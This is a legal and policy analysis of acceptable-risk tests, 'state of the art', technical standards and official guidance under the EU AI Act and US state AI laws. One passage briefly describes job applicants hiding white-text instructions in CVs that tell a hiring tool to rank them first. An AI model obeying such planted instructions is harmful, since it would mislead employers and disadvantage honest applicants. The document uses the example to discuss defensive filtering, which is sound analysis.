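"As low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) comes from British safety law. In the 1949 case *Edwards v National Coal Board*, Lord Justice Asquith said that a risk must be weighed against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. An employer may leave out a precaution only by showing that these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk. According to the HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, a precaution is therefore still compulsory if its burden somewhat outweighs its benefit.

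The third test weighs the remaining risk against the system's benefits. EU medical device law includes a version of this test, requiring manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the ratio of benefit to risk. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, give the example of a surgical device that uses electric current. Lowering its power until it no longer worked would reduce the risk but remove the benefit, so the law doesn't require it.

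The traffic software from earlier shows how far apart these tests can be. All the numbers here are invented. The software runs 400 junctions and prevents five serious collisions a year that the old timetable would have allowed. Its own errors cause two, mostly because it cuts crossing times short. Preventing a serious collision is worth €1 million. The company could add three measures:

| Extra measure | Cost per year | Collisions prevented per year | Cost per collision prevented |
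|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors that detect slow walkers at the 40 busiest junctions | €200,000 | 1.0 | €200,000 |
| The same sensors at the other 360 junctions | €1.2 million | 0.6 | €2 million |
| A second, independent computer at every junction | €6 million | 0.3 | €20 million |

Suppose the fixed limit is 1.2 collisions a year, and a cost is grossly disproportionate if it is more than three times the benefit. The last row of the next table shows what happens if the company ignores cost.

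| Test | Measures the company must add | Collisions the software still causes per year |
|---|---|---|
| Weighing benefits | None | 2.0 |
| Fixed limit | Sensors at the busiest junctions | 1.0 |
| ALARP | Sensors at every junction | 0.4 |
| As far as technically feasible | All three measures | 0.1 |

Weighing benefits is the least demanding test here, because the software prevents more collisions than it causes even before the company adds any precautions. Under this test alone, the company could skip sensors that cost a fifth of what they are worth. But it can also be the strictest test. If the software prevented only 0.3 collisions a year, it would fail because it would do more harm than good even with sensors everywhere, although it would still satisfy ALARP. The test therefore works better as a final check on whether to sell the system than as a way to choose precautions.

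ALARP depends on two figures that a company can adjust in its own favour. If a cost counts as grossly disproportionate once it reaches 1.5 times the benefit, the sensors at the quieter junctions are no longer compulsory. If preventing a collision is valued at €7 million, even the second computer becomes compulsory. Fraser and Bello y Villarino report that some risk managers use a higher multiple for greater risks, which suits AI systems that have a small chance of doing enormous harm.

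Ignoring cost can also make people less safe. All three measures cost €7.4 million a year, compared with €1.4 million for the sensors alone. If the city keeps its old timetable because of the higher cost, it avoids the software's last 0.1 collisions but has the five that the software would have prevented.

### Which test the AI Act uses

*Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) reads Article 9 as an ALARP duty, which would let a provider stop when further measures would be grossly disproportionate. This would be a sensible rule, but the text doesn't clearly contain it. Article 9's phrase "technically feasible" doesn't mention cost. In the *Edwards* judgment, as quoted in HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, "reasonably practicable" is a narrower term than "physically possible", and "technically feasible" seems closer to "physically possible".

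The drafting history also counts against Teichmann's reading. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed that residual risk be "reasonably judged" acceptable and that providers weigh their measures against a system's benefits. Neither proposal is in the final Article 9. But the article calls for "appropriate and targeted" measures and an "appropriate balance" in implementing them, and proportionality is a general principle of EU law. A court could therefore read a cost test into Article 9, but a provider would be taking a risk by relying on that.

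Medical device regulation shows what can happen when manufacturers are not allowed to consider cost in reducing risk. Fraser and Bello y Villarino recount that in 2010 the European Commission objected to a risk management standard that treated "as far as possible" like "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The revised version excluded economic considerations. The bodies that certify devices then complained that nobody knew when to stop reducing risk, and some consultants advised manufacturers to keep their economic analysis in a separate document. If companies are going to consider cost anyway, it is better for the authority to see their analysis.

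Teichmann is less convincing on risks that nobody knows how to reduce. Teichmann gives the example of a power-grid system with a rare fault that could cause a blackout, and suggests that the provider might call the risk acceptable until somebody finds a solution. Elsewhere, Teichmann takes the stricter view that a system should stay off the market if even state-of-the-art measures can't make its risk acceptable. The stricter view fits Article 9 better, because the article requires providers to reduce a risk as far as feasible and, separately, to ensure that the remaining risk is acceptable.

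### Trading away fundamental rights

The tests above add up harm across everyone, which is harder to defend when the harm is to people's rights. Suppose the 0.4 collisions that remain after ALARP all involve wheelchair users, while the five that the software prevents would have involved drivers. There would be fewer collisions in total, but at the expense of one group. Article 9 requires providers to consider effects on children and other vulnerable groups, but doesn't specify how much weight to give them.

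Teichmann notes that the Act sets no numerical threshold for bias or loss of privacy, and expects that systematic discrimination would count as an unacceptable residual risk. That seems right, since the provider of a hiring tool that unlawfully disadvantages disabled applicants can't offset this with faster hiring for everyone else. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights allows limits on many rights, but a law must provide for them, and they must be necessary and proportionate and leave the core of the right intact. Judging whether a limit is necessary requires asking whether a less harmful method would achieve the same aim, which a comparison of total benefits and harms can leave out.

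Cost still matters when a provider doesn't know whether its system violates a right. Suppose the provider tests the hiring tool on 300 disabled applicants and finds no disadvantage. A test on 3,000 would cost €400,000 and could reveal a disadvantage too small for the first test to detect. ALARP is a reasonable way to decide whether to pay for the larger test. But if that test reveals unlawful discrimination, the provider has to fix the tool or withdraw it, however much that costs.

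Engineers also probably shouldn't make these judgements alone. Fraser and Bello y Villarino argue that standards bodies lack the expertise and political legitimacy to decide how much risk to rights is acceptable, and they want regulators and affected people involved. The Parliament's draft would have brought in "experts and external stakeholders" when relevant, but the final Article 9 doesn't require this.

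### Three meanings of "state of the art"

Under Article 8 of the AI Act, high-risk systems must meet the Act's requirements, taking into account the "generally acknowledged state of the art". That phrase could mean what most competent companies do, the best method a company can obtain, or the frontier of research. German law has separate phrases for roughly these three levels, but the AI Act uses only one.

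The choice matters more when methods improve quickly. Suppose applicants hide instructions in their CVs, in white text that only software reads, telling a hiring tool to rank them first. In January most providers use a filter that catches 80% of these instructions. In March researchers publish a method that catches 97% in their experiments. Two vendors start selling a tested version in June, and by December most providers have adopted it.

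| Reading of "state of the art" | When a provider has to use the new method |
|---|---|
| Customary practice | December |
| Best available technique | June |
| Research frontier | March |

If 1,000 CVs a month contain hidden instructions, the old filter misses 200 and the new method misses 30. Under the reading based on customary practice, 1,530 more manipulated CVs therefore get through between March and December than under the reading based on the research frontier.

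Customary practice is a weak benchmark because a whole industry can be slow to adopt precautions or relax them together. Fraser and Bello y Villarino cite Google's 2023 announcement that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it was willing to take, which they attribute to competition from OpenAI. If big companies' practices define the state of the art, such a decision lowers the legal standard for everyone. Using the research frontier as the benchmark has the opposite problem, because it can require methods before they are proven in practice. The method published in March might reject honest CVs outside the laboratory.

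For high-risk systems, the most sensible reading of "state of the art" seems to be the best available technique. A draft of the Commission's request for standards, which Fraser and Bello y Villarino quote, defined the state of the art by "consolidated findings" and said it need not include research that is still experimental. The words "generally acknowledged" also fit this reading, since experts can accept a method before most companies use it. In medical devices, though, Fraser and Bello y Villarino find that "state of the art" has come to mean something closer to current good practice in industry.

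Technical standards don't fully settle what counts as the state of the art. According to Recital 121 of the Act, harmonised standards are "normally expected to reflect the state of the art". But if the state of the art is whatever the standard contains, a method that appears a month after the standard is published doesn't count until the next revision.

Providers may also have to upgrade systems they have already sold. Teichmann argues that acceptable residual risk shrinks as methods improve, so a bias that is tolerable today may not be in a few years. Article 9 supports this by requiring regular review throughout a system's life. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* suggests a limit, since a measure that is good practice for every new plant may not be reasonably practicable at an existing one. Software is usually cheaper to change than a chemical plant, so AI providers should be able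 to use this argument less often. It could still apply if an update meant retesting a surgical robot.

### "Reasonable care" and its repeal in Colorado

Reasonable care is judged by what a company did, even if the outcome was bad. In common-law negligence, courts consider the likelihood and severity of harm, the cost of precautions, and how much they would reduce the activity's usefulness. The economic version of this test requires a precaution if it costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent. Under that version, the traffic company would need sensors only at the busiest junctions. ALARP would also require them at the quieter ones because it is designed to give safety more weight than cost.

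Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination". Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law in April 2026, calling that term unconstitutionally vague (CFO Dive). On 14 May the governor signed a replacement. The 2024 Act will never take effect, and the new law drops its duty of care (Ropes & Gray, *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care*, 2026). The new law also drops the required risk assessment programmes and impact assessments (Morrison Foerster, 2026). In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, the digital rights group EPIC criticises the loss of important safety and testing requirements.

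The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies from 1 January 2027 to technology that materially influences decisions in areas such as jobs, loans, housing and insurance. Developers must document intended uses and known limitations. Deployers must tell people that they use the technology and, if a decision goes against somebody, explain the technology's role within 30 days. That person can then ask to correct wrong data and have a human reconsider the decision.

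Some of this is more precise than the EU's rules on oversight. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to override the decision, consider the primary evidence and not "default to the system output". But deployers must provide this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". A lender that refuses 50,000 applications a year could argue that reviewing them all would cost too much. The state's attorney general has to adopt rules on the review by 1 January, and those rules may narrow that exception.

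Reasonable care still matters in Colorado after the repeal because people can sue under ordinary negligence law, which the new statute doesn't replace. In *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), Goodwin expects businesses to keep using AI governance frameworks and standards to demonstrate reasonable care.

### Acceptance criteria for the most capable models

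Developers of the most capable models have even more say over what counts as acceptable. The AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risk from the most advanced capabilities that could spread widely through the EU. It presumes a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers a voluntary way to show compliance. The chairs who drafted its safety chapter assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

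The chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each one, the company works through these steps:

1. It defines measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached.
2. It justifies why using these tiers keeps the risk acceptable.
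3. It evaluates the model and estimates the probability and severity of harm.
4. It adds a safety margin, because tests may miss abilities and safeguards may fail.
5. It proceeds only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must, as necessary, restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and assess the risk again.

For example, a company might define a tier as "the model can take over a well-defended company network without human help". If its model succeeds in one of 20 simulated attacks, the company has to decide whether the model has reached the tier. The safety margin is a reason to treat it as if it had, since a determined attacker might get better results than the testers. The Code requires an "appropriate" margin but doesn't specify its size.

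Estimating probability and severity goes beyond companies' usual practice of just comparing test results with capability thresholds, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. But the Code also accepts a label such as "moderate" as an estimate, so a company can comply without giving a number that anyone could later check against events.

The Code's glossary defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, "beyond best practice", which is probably more demanding than what the phrase means for high-risk systems. Signatories must use evaluation methods at least that advanced. They generally update their reports on their most capable models every six months, and sooner if, for example, better evaluation methods seriously undermine the case for release. A company that makes both a general-purpose model and a hiring tool may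 therefore have to apply two meanings of the same phrase.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, also relies on companies' own criteria. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The law defines a catastrophe partly in numbers, as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. It doesn't specify how likely such an incident may be, beyond calling the risk "foreseeable and material".

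The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, forbade large developers to deploy a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. A court could have found a model too risky even if the developer's own framework allowed its deployment. But the governor signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments modelled on California's law, and the amended version relies on published frameworks instead of the ban.

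### Companies that set their own pass mark

Under these rules, two companies could test equally dangerous models and reach opposite conclusions about whether the risk is acceptable, even if both have measurable tiers and a written justification. One might treat a model as too risky once it helps a novice make a known pathogen, while the other might wait until it helps an expert design a new one.

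Risk tiers can be as vague as the law. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a template that defines an unacceptable tier as one where the risk "would be unacceptable" without adequate safeguards. This definition is circular, though the template adds specific examples. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set a threshold for biological risk at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, which leaves the company to decide how much help is meaningful.

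Defenders of this approach reply that companies have to commit to criteria in advance and let others see the result. CSET accepts that providers choose their own level of acceptable risk, but argues that predefined criteria stop them from adjusting it just before a release. Signatories must also give their full framework to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models, along with a report on each model explaining why its risks are acceptable. They need independent outside evaluators as well. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopaedia article, describes two exceptions, which apply when the model is similarly safe to one already shown to comply or when the company can't appoint a qualified evaluator.

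CSET's argument is too optimistic about advance commitment, because the Code lets companies update their frameworks as long as they record how and why. Anthropic made a similar update to its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing severe risks, before the Code existed. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed the group of insiders that one of its security standards had to protect against. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. The change may have been justified, but the earlier text didn't prevent it. Critics could object only because Anthropic had published both versions, which supports the case for publication.

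Competition can also weaken safety standards. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Even under these conditions, one company's weak safeguards could give others a reason to weaken theirs.

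Publishing a framework disciplines a company more if someone can reject the framework for being too lenient. The Code requires companies to publish only summaries, and only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, so outsiders may see less than the AI Office does. But following the Code doesn't conclusively prove that a company complies with the Act, so the AI Office could find that a company met its own criteria and still broke the law. California can penalise a developer for breaking its published framework, but has much less power over a developer that promises too little. This gives developers a reason to promise only what they are sure they can deliver.

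## Technical standards and the presumption of conformity

For high-risk systems, the EU planned to fill in much of the AI Act's missing detail through harmonised standards. A provider that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, which means it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The only harmonised standard that existed by October 2026 concerns how a company organises its work, not how well its AI performs.

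### How a harmonised standard comes about

CEN and CENELEC, which write the standards, are private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN. In 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI, called JTC 21. A harmonised standard goes through six steps:

1. **Request.** The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for standards on particular legal requirements. It did this for AI in May 2023, before the Act had passed, and replaced the request in June 2025.
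2. **Drafting.** Experts appointed by the national bodies write the text in working groups. Commission officials attend as observers and explain the law, but they don't draft or vote.
3. **Public enquiry.** The draft goes out for comment, and anyone with an interest can respond.
4. **Vote.** The national bodies vote. Approval takes enough countries in favour and enough of the population behind them. There is normally a second, formal vote, but ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), from the European Trade Union Confederation, explains that an AI standard can now skip it after a positive vote in the enquiry.
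5. **Assessment.** The Commission checks the finished standard against the Act and its own request.
6. **Reference.** If satisfied, the Commission publishes the standard's number and title in the Official Journal. Only then does the standard have legal effect.

The European Parliament or a member state can object afterwards. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

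The first standard to complete this process was EN 18286, on quality management, which failed its first vote. According to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), the enquiry closed at the end of January 2026 with 1,288 comments, and the countries in favour were too few and represented too little of the population. The committee set aside five days in London in March to discuss proposed responses to the comments. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication by the end of July. The reference that gives the standard legal effect followed on 14 October, eight and a half months after the enquiry closed (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*).

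### What the presumption gives a provider

Suppose the Commission has published a reference to a standard on human oversight, and the traffic company builds its stop function to that standard. An inspector doubts that the fixed timetable is a "safe state". Without the standard, the company would have to persuade the inspector that its own interpretation of Article 14 was right. Because the company followed the standard, the inspector has to assume that it meets the requirements the standard covers, and needs evidence to conclude otherwise. Inspectors in other member states have to start from the same assumption, which helps a company that sells in several of them.

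The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that companies relying on such standards are "automatically deemed compliant" with the law. That is too strong, because the presumption has several limits:

- It extends only to the requirements that the standard covers. A provider that follows a standard on logging gets no help with accuracy.
- It exists only once the reference is in the Official Journal. Tamponi and colleagues call an existing technical report on the robustness of neural networks a "harmonised standard", but CEN and CENELEC have merely adopted it, so following it creates no presumption.
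- The provider must actually have done what the standard requires. An inspector can ask for the test logs.
- An authority can overturn it. If the traffic signals go dark whenever somebody presses the button, the company can't defend itself by pointing to the standard.
- It concerns the AI Act only. A rejected job applicant can still sue under discrimination law.

EN 18286 supports Article 17, which requires providers to have a quality management system, meaning written procedures for things like design, testing and handling data. A standard of this kind covers whether a company has a procedure for testing accuracy but doesn't specify how accurate the product must be.

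There is some doubt about whether following prEN 18286 creates a presumption of conformity with Article 17. The European Commission's 2025 request describes the presumption as applying to the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, not Article 17. In *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post on the draft, Adam Leon Smith wrote only that following it would "hopefully" create one. The Commission presumably believes the standard does, or it would have had little reason to publish the reference to it.

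### Documents that look like harmonised standards

Three other kinds of document do similar work with different legal effects.

| Document | Who is behind it | What a company gets by following it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | CEN and CENELEC write it; the Commission publishes the reference | A presumption of conformity for the requirements covered |
| Common specification | The Commission adopts it under Article 41 | The same presumption; a company that departs from it must justify its own solution as at least equivalent |
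| Code of practice | Independent experts draft it with industry and others, under the Commission's AI Office | A recognised way to show compliance, without a presumption |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The international bodies ISO and IEC | A certificate for the organisation's management system, without a presumption |

The European Commission may write common specifications as a fallback if, for example, the standards bodies refuse its request, deliver late, or produce standards that deal poorly with fundamental rights. The current delay alone might justify them. But in February 2026 the Commission told the Ombudsman that it wasn't planning any, because it values the industry consensus behind standards. It preferred to fill the gap with guidance, and would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate.

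The European Parliament's research service points out that the Code of Practice for general-purpose models brings no presumption of conformity, although the Commission presents it as comparable to a harmonised standard. This is unlikely to change soon, because by October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested standards for these models.

ISO/IEC 42001 is the standard most easily mistaken for proof of compliance, because companies can already be certified against it. The certificate covers the organisation, so a hospital that buys a melanoma app from a certified company learns that the company manages its AI work in an orderly way, but not how many melanomas the app finds. The European Commission considered the standard for Article 17 and rejected it, partly because the standard uses "risk" in a different sense from the Act.

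CEN and CENELEC have put ISO/IEC 42001 to a vote as a European standard. If adopted, it would have the same "EN" prefix as EN 18286, which may make the two easier to confuse. ETUC notes that nobody intends to harmonise ISO/IEC 42001 under the AI Act.

### The missed deadlines and the remaining drafts

CEN and CENELEC missed their first deadline, in April 2025. The European Parliament's researchers put the second deadline in August 2025, while a paper from the Council of the EU puts it in August 2026. Most of the standards missed both dates.

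The drafts had problems besides lateness. In February 2025, about a dozen European Commission officials reviewed all of them and criticized how detailed the requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each one covered. That October, the two bodies took what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls exceptional measures. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to make the standards available by the end of 2026.

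The next table lists the main drafts with the articles they support. The titles come from Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body. "pr" marks a draft.

| Draft | Subject | Article of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | 10 |
| prEN 18283 | Managing bias | 10 |
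| prEN 18229-1, with ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging | 12 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | 13 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | 14 |
| prEN 18281 | Evaluating the accuracy of computer vision | 15 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | 43 |

People in Germany could comment on the human oversight draft until 7 October 2026. If the remaining steps take as long as they did for EN 18286, the standard's reference will appear in late June 2027. Providers would then have about five months to apply the standard before the rules for Annex III systems start on 2 December 2027. If the first vote is positive, the reference could appear sooner.

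### What the drafts cover

DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of the human oversight draft, takes up several questions that Article 14 leaves open. Its free table of contents lists, for example, clauses on the "reaction timeframe" and on "overload and conflict".

Another clause covers testing for automation bias, which goes beyond the awareness that the Act requires. But the clauses on awareness and testing together take up less than a page, so the draft probably leaves most of the test design to the provider.

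The draft sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring, and it has a clause for cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible. The categories and the clause both suggest that the drafters, too, think Article 14 permits review after the fact. This matters for AI agents that act faster than anyone can approve their actions. For biometric identification, a clause on keeping reviewers independent may settle whether the second reviewer can see the first one's verdict.

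The status of the standard on accuracy and robustness is less certain. According to ETUC, a draft covering both was nearly ready in February 2026 to go to the Commission as prEN 18229-2. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues discuss it under the same number. By July, that number belonged to the transparency draft, and the Luxembourg list had no general draft on accuracy or robustness. The list includes only major projects, so the work may be continuing under another number.

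Two narrower projects remain, one on computer vision and one on language (ISO/IEC 23282). The language project covers how to choose, apply and interpret evaluation methods. The developer of a melanoma app might be able to use the computer vision standard, but neither project would help a bank whose software scores borrowers from a table of incomes and debts.

### Whether a standard can settle a vague term

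The European Commission assesses standards against a checklist it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. A standard should avoid interpreting legal requirements or repeating them unsuitably. It should also be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and others should be able to reproduce its tests. Meeting all these criteria is hard when the legal requirement uses a word like "appropriate".

A standard could include any of three clauses on accuracy. "The system shall be sufficiently accurate" restates the law. "The system shall find at least 90% of cases" is easy to test, but it sets one meaning of "appropriate" for every use, and 90% would be too low for some uses and unattainable for others. A third clause could read, "Before testing, the provider shall record how many false alarms it considers as bad as one missed case, and shall derive its threshold from that figure." An inspector can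 check whether the provider did this. The clause doesn't specify the figure, so the provider still makes the hardest decision.

Most of the drafts seem closest to the third clause. According to ETUC, the risk management draft sets out methods for checking whether a set of measures achieves an acceptable level of risk, and the dataset draft defines metrics for qualities such as representativeness. ETUC's descriptions of these two drafts include no level that every provider must reach.

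The checklist also favours requirements on the product over requirements on a company's competence or resources. This makes sense for a lift, but whether human oversight works depends heavily on the deployer's staffing. A standard can require the provider to state how many alerts one overseer can handle, but it is much less suited to making a deployer, such as a city, hire more overseers.

The draft on bias has a different gap. ETUC reports that it addresses bias that the provider or deployer did not intend, in line with their specifications for the system. If an employer deliberately asks for hiring software that favours applicants without career breaks, any disadvantage to parents would match the specifications. The standard might then do little to address it, even though the employer could still be breaking discrimination law.

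Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue in *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default* (2024) that standards bodies shouldn't try to settle such questions anyway. Standards bodies could answer the hard moral questions themselves, but engineers on a technical committee have no democratic mandate to decide what fairness requires. They could instead write down whatever consensus already exists, but that would give a false sense of safety where the consensus is mistaken, and would leave the remaining questions to AI developers. The paper recommends a third option, in which standards require companies to test, document and publicly report enough for people closer to each use to answer these questions.

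Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell raise a related objection in *The European Approach to Regulating AI through Technical Standards* (2024). They argue that although technical committees have long experience with product safety, legislators and courts should decide when an interference with a fundamental right is acceptable.

The usual reply is that standards bodies rarely do what these scholars worry about. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues observe that European standards typically avoid hard moral questions and that, in any case, there is no scientific consensus on acceptable error rates across domains. A standard that must cover both exam scoring and border control can hardly do more than set out a procedure.

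That seems right about standards that cover every sector, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because a procedural standard can still bring a presumption of conformity. Of the two melanoma providers from earlier, one treats a missed cancer as 20 times as bad as a false alarm and the other as 500 times, and both could follow the third clause perfectly. If the standard is presented as covering the whole accuracy requirement, the law then presumes that both apps are accurate enough, and an authority that thinks 20 is far too low has to prove it. Each provider's own value judgement therefore gets legal protection, even though the standards body never made one.

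A fairly simple remedy is to use Annex ZA, the part of each harmonised standard that matches its clauses to the legal requirements they cover. The annex could state that the standard covers how to measure accuracy but not whether the result is good enough, so the presumption of conformity would apply only to the measurement method. If the drafters claimed more, the Commission could refuse to publish the standard's reference or publish it with a restriction. Providers would get less certainty, but they would know which part of their file they still had to defend. Where the EU wants a common threshold, a common specification is probably the better instrument, since the Commission would be answerable for the number.

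### Who takes part

Even a procedural standard determines what providers have to test, so it matters who writes it. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on the EU, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the work on AI standards.

The European Commission replied that, according to a survey, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of JTC 21's experts. The survey doesn't quite show that, because only 146 of the 195 eligible people responded, and ETUC warns that they may not be representative. More than half of the respondents means at least 74 people, who would be only 38% of those eligible if all 49 who didn't answer worked for companies. The number of experts is also a poor measure of influence, because a company can pay somebody to work on a draft full time while a charity may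 struggle to send anyone to a five-day meeting.

The Commission also argues that writing standards takes technical expertise, and that companies are the main users of the standards. Both are fair reasons to include industry, but they don't show that other groups have enough of a voice. They also apply better to large companies than to small ones. Robert Kilian, Linda Jäck and Dominik Ebel interviewed 23 organisations for *European AI Standards* (2025). They report that compliance costs are a particular burden for smaller firms, and that participation in writing standards is uneven. Smaller firms therefore risk paying the most, relative to their size, for rules they had little part in writing. *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*, from the EESC, the EU's advisory body for employers, workers and civil society, calls for funding and simpler access so that small firms, trade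 unions and civil society can take part.

### Public access to standards and drafts

Standards bodies earn money by selling their documents, so the public has often had to pay to read rules with legal effect. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, challenged this after the Commission refused to give them four harmonised standards on toys and on nickel in products such as jewellery. In March 2024 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in their favour because harmonised standards form part of EU law through their legal effects, and an overriding public interest therefore justified disclosing them.

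The European Commission accepts that it must disclose such standards, but only once it has published the reference. On that view, anyone can now ask the Commission for EN 18286 but has no similar right to the drafts. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of April 2026, points out that the Court took no position in its judgment on agendas, minutes or lists of participants.

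Access to drafts varies. Greece's standards body put the text of CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025) online, while DIN sells the human oversight draft from €105.20. People outside the committee find it much harder to learn who argued for which position. The committee's online platform lists which national body appointed each expert, but not the expert's employer. A code of conduct restricts what participants can reveal about one another's identity or affiliation.

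The European Commission has changed how it describes its responsibility for harmonised standards. In January 2025 it wrote that it was "not responsible for the content" that CEN and CENELEC produce, or for how they produce it. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry that September and asked how this fitted with *James Elliott Construction*, a 2016 judgment in which the Court relied on the Commission's detailed monitoring of harmonised standards. In its February 2026 reply, the Commission accepted responsibility for monitoring the work and checking the result, but still not for the technical content.

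It also defended the secrecy, arguing that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. This argument is reasonable for the text of a draft they hope to sell, but much weaker for a list of experts' employers, because the list is no substitute for the standard. Privacy is a better reason to withhold names, though the committee could publish how many experts work for each company without naming anyone.

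On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Ombudsman can't compel the Commission to act. The request also came after the public enquiry on the human oversight draft had closed in Germany, so any change may come too late for people who wanted to know whose experts wrote the draft before they commented on it.

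## Official guidance, worked examples and regulatory sandboxes

Most of the harmonised standards are unfinished, so providers have to rely mainly on official guidance to interpret vague phrases. This guidance often uses examples. The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI contrast software that infers emotions from how somebody types with software that infers them from the text of an article. The Act's rules on emotion recognition apply only to systems that use biometric data, and only the software that analyses typing does.

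The pair gives a clear case inside the category, a clear case outside it, and the feature that distinguishes them, which a reader can look for in a new case. Suppose a helpdesk tool judges customers' moods from their words and from the pauses between keystrokes. It uses biometric data because it analyzes how people type, even if the words contribute most of the information.

The comparison works because the two examples are so alike. If the Commission had compared the typing software with a camera that spots abandoned luggage, readers wouldn't know whether the typing, the emotion or the presence of a person made the difference.

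### A borderline job-description generator

A provider can exempt a system with a use listed in Annex III from the high-risk rules if, for example, the system performs only a "narrow procedural task" or a "preparatory task". The draft guidelines illustrate this with software that writes job descriptions. The software is exempt if a recruiter lists the tasks and necessary qualifications and it only writes them up, but it is high-risk if it works out the qualifications itself from a general description of the job.

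In a borderline case, a recruiter enters "good English" and "driving licence", and the software writes "native-level English and a clean driving licence". The provider sells the software only as a drafting tool, and the recruiter approves the text without noticing the change. But the software has raised both requirements, and someone who speaks good English as a second language may not apply. This product is closer to the high-risk example on the deciding feature.

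The recruiter's approval doesn't change that, since human involvement alone doesn't exempt a system. The provider could make the software copy the qualifications word for word, and test this on a few thousand inputs. In this case, an engineer can work out what to build from two examples.

### A CV database with no clear deciding feature

Another pair of examples in the same draft is much less helpful. The exempt example is software that organises the CVs an employer has received into a searchable database. The high-risk example is a sourcing tool that searches job boards, social media and a recruitment agency's own CV databases, and produces a shortlist of people who match a recruiter's criteria.

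Suppose an employer's database holds 600 applications. A recruiter searches for "forklift, night shifts", gets 200 results ranked by relevance, and reads the first 30. Nobody reads the CVs of the other 170 applicants who matched. The search is exempt if the deciding feature is the source of the CVs, because it covers only applications that the employer received, but it is probably high-risk if the deciding feature is whether the software selects applicants.

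The draft's explanation of the exemption doesn't settle this, because it describes the database as a narrow procedural task but cites the provision on preparatory tasks. A preparatory task has to come before the assessment of candidates, while a narrow procedural task can take place during it. A recruiter who searches the database to decide whom to interview has arguably started the assessment.

According to other passages, software that scores or ranks data isn't performing a narrow procedural task, and giving certain applications priority counts as evaluating candidates. Any system that profiles people is also ineligible for the exemption, and profiling includes predicting how well someone would do a job. So the relevance ranking is probably high-risk, while a list in order of arrival is probably exempt. A provider that read only the database example could easily have concluded that the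 ranking was exempt.

An example can also conflict with the rule it illustrates. The draft treats sole traders as natural persons, whose credit scores fall under the high-risk rules. In its example, a credit score for the owner of an unincorporated business doesn't count as evaluating a natural person if it uses only business data. But a self-employed baker's takings are also the baker's income. The example makes sense only if the kind of data determines whether a score evaluates a natural person, and the rule doesn't include that condition.

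### What the Commission has published

| Subject of the guidelines | Published | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | February 2025 | In use, but older than the ban on AI-generated intimate images |
| Definition of an AI system | February 2025 | In use |
| Transparency duties | 20 July 2026 | In use |
| Which systems are high-risk | 19 May 2026, as a draft | No final version yet |
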